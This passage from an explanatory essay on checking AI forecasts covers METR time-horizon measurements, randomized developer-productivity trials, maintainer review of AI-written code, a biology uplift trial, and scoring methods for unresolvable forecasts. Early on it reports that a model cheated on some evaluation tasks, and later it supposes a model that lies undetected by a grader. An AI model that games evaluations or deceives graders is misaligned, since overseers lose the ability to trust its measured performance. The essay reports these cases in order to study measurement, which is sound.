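| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | over 11 times too low |

The forecast lies inside both published intervals, so neither of the first two results is strong evidence against it. Those intervals cover uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite and how the attempts turned out, but not the choice between the rules, which makes a more than twentyfold difference.

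How to score attempts in which the model cheated depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the aim is to measure how often the model delivers honest work, cheating should count as failure. Measuring what the model *could* do requires knowing whether it would have succeeded without cheating, which the test can't show. Counting all these attempts as failures probably makes the model look less able than it is, and counting them all as successes makes it look more able. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

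METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a sensible way to judge the risk from one model, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion to test whether the trend has continued, because METR reached it partly by assuming that the trend had continued.

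### Keeping a forecast checkable

When a test is corrected, the best remedy is to run both old and new models on the corrected version. In version 1.1 of its task suite, released in January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite (METR, 2026).

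Forecasters can use such results to convert an old prediction. When Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours, the longest measured was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, so she was in effect predicting a fivefold increase. The same model's first estimate under version 1.1 was 5 hours 20 minutes, so her prediction becomes about 26.6 hours. This conversion assumes that the change of tasks multiplied every model's horizon by the same amount. Forecasters could check how closely that holds by comparing the ratio of new to old horizon for all 14 models.

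The conversion gets harder when the new tasks differ in kind. METR (2026) called version 1.1 "nearly saturated" shortly after its release, meaning that the best models were already completing most of it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

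According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

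If tasks that require judgement count towards the horizon, a forecast made for well-defined software tasks could look too high because the test has changed. Reporting a separate result for each kind of task would keep the old forecast testable. It would also be relevant to a wider dispute. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than METR's tasks suggest.

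When people disagree about which rule to use, a forecaster can name the one that will decide the outcome and also report the error under the others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would be METR's usual rule, because it was in place beforehand. But a reader who saw only that the forecast was "2.1 times too high" would not know that it was too low under another rule.

A measurement beyond the range of the test should count as a lower bound. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If the result is "at least 16 hours", a forecast of 8 hours was too low by at least a factor of two, but nobody can say how far off a forecast of 24 hours was.

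One solution for probabilistic forecasts is to score the probability they gave to values above the bound. If Cotra's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her median of 24 hours and 20% chance of less than 15 hours imply about a 77% chance of 16 hours or more, for a log loss of 0.27. A rival forecast with the same spread but a median of 60 hours would have given about a 99% chance, for a loss of 0.01. The rival gets the better score even if the true value is 20 hours. A lower bound can only penalize forecasts for being too low, so it can't show which of two forecasts is more accurate when both lie mostly above it.

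A forecaster can prepare for this by naming a fallback measure in advance. Along with the time horizon, Cotra predicted that the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of 2026. The index combines 37 benchmarks, and Epoch AI can add harder ones as models improve, so it is less likely to saturate, though it still has the faults of the benchmarks it includes. Her forecast was almost the same as the baseline, since the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. If the top score reaches 169, that will show that the trend continued, but not that she could predict it better than someone who extended the trend in a straight line.

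## Predicting the effect of AI on people's work

A forecast that AI will make programmers faster is about the difference between how long their work takes and how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. Comparing the jobs people chose to do with AI with those they did alone can be misleading. Suppose AI makes no difference to speed, but programmers use it for easy jobs that take one hour and do the hard three-hour jobs themselves. AI would then seem to cut the time by two-thirds. Random assignment removes this distortion. If a coin flip decides whether a programmer may use AI for each job, both groups will on average contain the same mix of easy and hard jobs. The effect on any single job stays unknown, but researchers can estimate the average effect:

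effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

A result of −50% means that jobs take half as long with AI allowed, and +100% means that they take twice as long.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR ran a trial of this kind with 16 programmers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). All of them regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and they had worked on those projects for five years on average.

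Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each had taken. METR also collected forecasts from economists and machine-learning experts, who had a detailed description of the trial and were offered money for accuracy.

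| Forecast or estimate | Change in time with AI allowed | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% | 1.95x |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.9x |
| Developers, beforehand | −24% | 1.6x |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% | 1.5x |
| Baseline of no effect | 0% | 1.2x |
| Measured | +19% | |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so all the forecasts were far outside it. Even after doing the work, the developers believed that AI had saved them time.

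They were much better at judging the tasks themselves. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. These forecasts also helped correct for chance differences between the two groups of tasks created by the coin flips. Before any adjustment, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but they had looked slightly harder from the start. Adjusting for expected difficulty reduced the slowdown to 19%.

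Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their code, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability contributed to the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Someone working on a small new project or in unfamiliar code might have been faster with the same tools. The result is therefore strong evidence against the forecasts for this trial, but weaker evidence about programmers in general. The result also led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025.

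### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time returning developers took by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

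METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no saving.

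Some developers also failed to finish tasks for which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. This can bias the comparison even among the submitted tasks, because the finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be comparable. Others had trouble estimating how long a task had taken, since they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant to give up AI.

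METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls the data very weak evidence of how much more. The estimated 18% saving for returning developers would therefore not confirm a forecast of 20%.

Giving everyone the same fixed set would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but those tasks might not resemble their normal work. METR is also considering assigning people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI might be even less willing to join, and an effect would be harder to detect.

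### From passing tests to software that people use

A forecast about software can concern any of several steps between writing code and people using it. AI-written code might pass a benchmark's tests but still be unacceptable to the *maintainers*, the people who decide what goes into a project. To measure how often this happens, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code) with solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

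The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed the tests into the project, some because of poor style and others because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem. On average, the share they would accept was 24 percentage points below the test score.

That figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. Without this adjustment the gap is 35 points. The adjusted rates are better for comparing AI solutions with human ones that were good enough to merge, but the unadjusted rates are closer to the chance that a particular reviewer will accept a solution.

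The models may be capable of acceptable work despite the gap, because they had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their code after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, a forecaster could predict a SWE-bench score perfectly, even on a version without faulty questions, and be far off about how much of the code is mergeable.

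Companies often count pull requests because their systems already record them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

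To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI increased output by 46%. The rest of the rise coincided with changes across the whole company, some of which AI may also have caused. Two methods that compared AI users only with people who had not yet started using AI gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI.

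The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the developers produced more new features and bug fixes, which suggests that they were not simply splitting their work into more pieces to meet the public target. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Merged pull requests therefore received less human scrutiny on average than before. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure would miss many kinds of fault.

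In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed programmers' work through to the release of software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because apparent non-users today might be using AI privately. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases of finished versions by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

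The 180% figure is an average of individual percentage changes, so it can be much larger than the rise in total activity. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Interactive coding agents raised commits by 109% on average, but by 62% among the most active quarter of developers.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. As an illustration, suppose that the two contribute equally at one stage of production:

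output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Here *A* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If *H* stays the same, raising *A* to 2.8 increases output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would increase it by only 26%.

Bottlenecks may not be the only reason app use didn't grow. The additional apps could be worse, or people might need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies make for internal use.

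The forecasts and goals concerned different steps:

| Step | Result | Prediction or goal about this step |
|---|---|---|
| Code passes tests | 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 | Median forecast of 88% in the AI Digest survey |
| Maintainers would merge it | 24 points below the test score, on average | None |
| Time to finish a task | 19% longer in early 2025 | Forecasts by developers, economists and machine-learning experts |
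| Pull requests per developer | 2.09 times the baseline; 1.46 times as the estimated effect of AI | The company's goal of doubling |
| Releases | Up 30% | None |
| Use of new apps | No increase | None |

These results come from different people, tools and periods, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. But they show how one forecaster could correctly predict that AI will nearly triple programmers' activity while another correctly predicts that people will hardly notice any increase in useful software.

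### A biology trial with few successes

The nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants had eight weeks and all the equipment, but no teaching. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

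Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. The last column below shows one median divided by the other.

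| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately. The virologists predicted them least accurately, but their ratio was closest to the measured one. All three predicted ratios lie within the trial's interval. The forecasts also imply that AI would raise the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points. These differences all fall outside the approximate 95% interval calculated from the counts, which runs from −10 to +7, although the superforecasters' does so only narrowly. Even doubling the success rate would have added less than 7 points, because so few people succeeded without AI.

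### What "no significant difference" means

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with AI would succeed, but the main result can't settle whether AI gave modest help. If AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, we would expect about 59% of the nine people who succeeded to come from the AI group, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Four of the nine did, which favours "no effect" over this modest effect by only about 1.4 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still give the modest effect a probability of about 42%.

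Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they found without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have needed roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold rise in the success rate, from 6.6% to 9.2%.

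Hong and colleagues found more evidence in the separate tasks. For example, 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. They then combined the results of all five laboratory tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

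This estimate is a reason to expect modest uplift, but it doesn't confirm it, because the interval includes the possibility of no effect and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks. The estimate is stronger evidence against large uplift, since a threefold effect on a typical task lies outside the interval. To test a prediction of modest uplift with a trial, a forecaster should register the smallest effect that would count as support and check beforehand that the trial is large enough to detect it.

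### Results about models that have been replaced

Trials take months, and AI companies may release several models in that time. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 AI and warns against using it to estimate the worst that current AI could enable. This is a serious objection to treating an old trial as a forecast, because a finding that AI slowed experts down in early 2025 doesn't show that it still does.

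Old trials can still help researchers interpret measures that are quicker to collect, just as occasional measurements of a true outcome help doctors judge a surrogate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed the value of their work. METR's *Featured Research* reports that the median answer was an increase by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, but says there are reasons to doubt that the true effect is so large.

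The 2025 trial gives one such reason. The developers in it thought their tasks had taken 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but the tasks had taken 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's answers by 1.5 would give 0.9 to 1.3 times, anything from a slight loss to a moderate gain.

This correction is too crude to use as an estimate. It assumes that people in different jobs, using much better tools, misjudge AI's help as much as those 16 developers did. The survey was also about value, while the trial measured speed. AI might let someone build a chart in one hour instead of ten. If the chart is only worth two hours of other work, AI has made that person ten times as fast but only twice as productive.

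In the biology trial, participants with AI thought it less helpful in the last week than in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. People therefore don't always become too enthusiastic about AI as they use it, and correcting their estimates of its usefulness based on another kind of work could make those estimates less accurate.

Calibration works better when the trial and the quicker measure cover the same tool and period. Demirer and colleagues estimated that autocomplete raised commits by 36%, which they found consistent with an earlier field experiment on the same tool. This supports their method for autocomplete, but not necessarily for newer agents, whose users may differ more from other developers. To calibrate self-reports, researchers could ask participants in each new trial the survey questions and compare their answers with the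 measured effect.

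## Judging forecasts whose outcome cannot be observed

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 10%, and another puts it at zero. If humanity survives, the forecast of zero has a log loss of 0 and the forecast of 10% has a loss of 0.11. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The forecaster who said zero therefore gets the better score whenever anyone can compare them, even if the true risk was 10%.

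Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 in time to help people who have to act on it now. Forecasts about AGI are even harder to judge because people disagree about what the term means. Researchers have proposed several ways to assess such forecasts without checking whether the event happened.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some errors are visible before anything has happened. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 has made a mistake, because anything that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2035. Changing both numbers to 35% would lower the forecaster's total squared error whatever happens:

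| Outcome | Error of 40% and 30% | Error of 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2030 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| AGI arrives between 2031 and 2035 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| AGI doesn't arrive by 2035 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists several rules for catching such mistakes. If F(P) is the probability that a forecaster gives to P, then

- F(P) + F(not P) = 1;
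- F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same thing;
- F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q;
- F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q).

For instance, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that one country will license AI developers by 2030, a 20% chance that another will, and a 40% chance that at least one of them will. To be consistent, the forecaster must also give a 10% chance that both will.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing AI systems for consistency when people can't judge their answers. They found that GPT-4 predicted sports records that moved back and forth over the years, although a record can only improve or stay the same. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record. In each case, the researchers could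 tell that something was wrong without knowing the right answer.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies all four rules while knowing nothing. So does one who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2035, or one who gives 90% and 95%. A forecaster who fails may be more accurate than one who passes. If AGI arrives in 2029, the contradictory forecasts of 40% and 30% will have less than half the squared error of the coherent 1% and 2%.

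### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggested scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. An organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two groups that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Anyone who expects the other group to research the question carefully should predict that group's median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

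Forecasters rewarded for matching each other's answers could also all win by being lazy. If everyone answers zero when asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, they all match perfectly. Karger and colleagues show that one participant known to work hard is enough to prevent this, provided everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. That condition is doubtful for AI, where careful people reach very different conclusions.

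Their model also shows what happens when a forecaster thinks the others are wrong. The forecast that serves her best is

*f* = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π),

where α is how much she cares about being right and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. If she expects the others to be right on average, the two estimates are equal and she reports what she believes. But suppose she puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60% and expects the other group to say 20%. If π is three times α, she will report 30%, and a larger prize would pull her answer closer to 20%.

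To test whether the method makes forecasts less accurate, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for coming closest to the outcomes, another competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had its prizes drawn by lottery. The table gives the median error in standard deviations, relative to the average of the lottery group, so lower numbers are better.

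| How people could win | Error of best estimates | Error of whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Best estimates were about equally accurate whether people competed under outcome scoring or reciprocal scoring (*p* = 0.40). Across the whole range of estimates, people judged by outcomes did better (*p* = 0.03), and those judged by reciprocal scoring improved on the lottery group by about two-thirds as much.

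This is good evidence that people will try to be accurate when their prize depends on matching a skilled panel. But the superforecasters in the study were also competing for accuracy prizes, on questions that would resolve within weeks. Nothing similar keeps the panel's answers accurate when the question is about 2100.

A second study used reciprocal scoring on the unobservable effects of policies that the American government might have adopted against Covid-19. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted the number of deaths with no change in policy and under each of 13 alternatives. The teams ranked the alternatives similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But the median forecast for 2020 with no change in policy was 280,000 deaths, and the reported number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had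 died by the end of September.

The error in total deaths doesn't prove the ranking of policies was wrong. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to the three-week stay-at-home order the forecasters considered the best single policy. The teams' agreement is limited evidence of whether the ranking was right, because both could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to scores based on outcomes, which seems the right role for it.

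### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Reciprocal scoring gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. *Peer prediction* is the general name for methods that reward people by comparing their answers with other people's, and some versions don't favour the majority. The best known is the one that Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then scores

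ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

For example, suppose 100 researchers say whether AGI will arrive by 2040. Thirty say yes, and each of them predicts that 40% of the group will say yes. The other 70 say no, and each of them predicts that 15% will say yes. The predicted shares are

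yes: 0.40^0.3 × 0.15^0.7 = 20.1%

no: 0.60^0.3 × 0.85^0.7 = 76.6%.

"Yes" therefore scores ln(30/20.1) = 0.40, and "no" scores ln(70/76.6) = −0.09. The minority answer scores higher because more people gave it than the group expected.

The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes that AGI will arrive by 2040 will usually expect "yes" to be a more common answer than the rest of the group predicts, so she can maximise her expected score by answering honestly. The proof assumes that the others answer honestly, that the group is large, and that everyone would draw the same conclusions from the same information.

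Researchers have since used answers that are more common than people predicted to find the truth as well as honest opinions. The data science podcast Data Skeptic explains the method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because they know it is an important city. People who know the capital is Harrisburg can also foresee that many others will get it wrong, so "no" is more common than the group predicts. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, a big advantage of the method is that the organisers never have to learn the right answer.

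Nobody knows the date of AGI the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. The answer given by the 30 researchers who said yes would score 0.40 whether they have better information or work at companies where optimism is more widespread than outsiders realise.

A whole group can also share an error. Suppose 100 engineers judge whether a model is honest, and all of them rely on a grader that misses most of the model's lies. Everyone predicts that 80 will call the model honest, and 90 do. "Honest" scores 0.12 and "dishonest" scores −0.69, although the model is dishonest and every engineer answered sincerely. Researchers can expose a bad grader by planting lies for it to find, but they have no known date for AGI to check forecasts against. At best, the truth serum reveals what people believe about that date.

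### Letting a panel decide

Another option is to ask a group of people later whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for AGI with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. It asked panelists how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if they do, in what year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a probability of 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

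The 2050 date for AGI applies only if the panel ever agrees. Someone who held exactly these views would therefore give agreement by 2050 a probability of 80% × 50% = 40%, rather than 50%. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are only a rough guide to the experts' views, because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

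The forecast is also about a vote. A panel resembles a grader in that it can miss AGI or announce it too early:

chance of agreement = recall × chance of AGI + false-positive rate × (1 − chance of AGI).

Someone who trusts the panel completely and gives AGI an 80% chance will answer 80%. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance will also answer 80% if they think the panel is certain to recognise it and has a 50% chance of declaring it even if it hasn't arrived. Few of today's panelists will still be voting in the 2090s, so the answer also depends on how their successors vote.

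The Institute had a related difficulty with an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after readers objected. An answer of 30%, for example, could mean that 30% of the panel is sure to choose "rapid", or that there is a 30% chance that everyone will.

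A clear definition makes votes easier to predict. The Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But in a footnote in the same article, the AGI question is about a system that outperforms the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Some systems would meet only one of these descriptions.

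A panel can at least average out the peculiarities of its members. One question in the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament relied instead on a single person, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written widely about superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. Their answers depend both on when AGI arrives and on how cautious Bostrom is about announcing it.

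### Tests that stand in for general intelligence

Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, uses a list of tests for its question about "weakly general AI". A single AI system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person through conversation;
- get at least 90% on a test of common sense that involves working out what ambiguous words refer to;
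- do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

People can still disagree about these criteria, even though they seem precise. The question bases its Turing test standard on the Loebner Prize, a competition that no longer runs, so somebody has to choose a replacement. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could reject it however good it is at mathematics. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that starts a separate game-playing program counts as a single system.

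In July 2026 the median forecast for this question was August 2028. AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is far harder than the SAT, a year earlier, so doubts about mathematical ability can't explain much of the delay. The date may partly reflect how long forecasters expect it to take for somebody to run all four tests on one system under the right conditions, since a developer has little commercial reason to teach its best model an Atari game from 1984.

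The question therefore forecasts when someone will demonstrate a system that passes these tests to Metaculus's satisfaction. A system could pass them and be useless in most jobs, or do most jobs without anyone having tested it on the game. Some forecasters may also respond to the phrase "weakly general AI" without thinking much about the criteria, in which case the median mixes answers to two questions. A comparison with another Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", shows that the definition matters a great deal. That question has harder tests, and its median in July was October 2032, four years later.

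### Whether a good record carries over

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but one option is to trust people whose forecasts about the last few years were right. The Forecasting Research Institute tested part of this idea in a 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics forecast both events a few years away and the risk of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

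By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared each person's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast the near future well were not consistently more or less worried about the long term.

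The Institute compared short-range accuracy with long-range *opinions*, since long-range accuracy is still unknown. The finding therefore doesn't show that good short-range forecasters are bad at long-range forecasting. It means that we can't tell from the participants' records so far which opinion to trust. The study could also have missed a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level, and the participants were mostly skilled forecasters whose accuracy may not have differed much.

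A comparison limited to AI seems to favour the experts. On average, they gave a 24.6% probability to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks and competitions, while the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. But the climate technology experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

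The experts in both fields had thus expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Even if the experts understand AI better, predicting a benchmark score is different from predicting whether AI will kill people. Someone could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about how well developers will control the systems.

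The tournament also gives reason for caution about the records, because individual forecasters failed to beat either a forecast of no change or a simple extension of the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe other ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve, including comparing people's forecasts with each other and observing how they behave. Researchers can test these signs of skill only on questions whose answers are known, so whether these signs work for forecasts about 2100 remains uncertain.

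The LEAP panel gave a median year of 2050 for AGI. In spring 2026, its median expert also predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured at an 80% success rate would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel had probably underestimated the speed of progress on METR's tasks. This is some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much, because the panelists may have been right about how hard the remaining steps to AGI will be.

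More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The Institute can then check whether people who were accurate about the first three years were also accurate about the first eight. If they were, that would be the first direct evidence from this group that skill at short forecasts carries over to longer ones.
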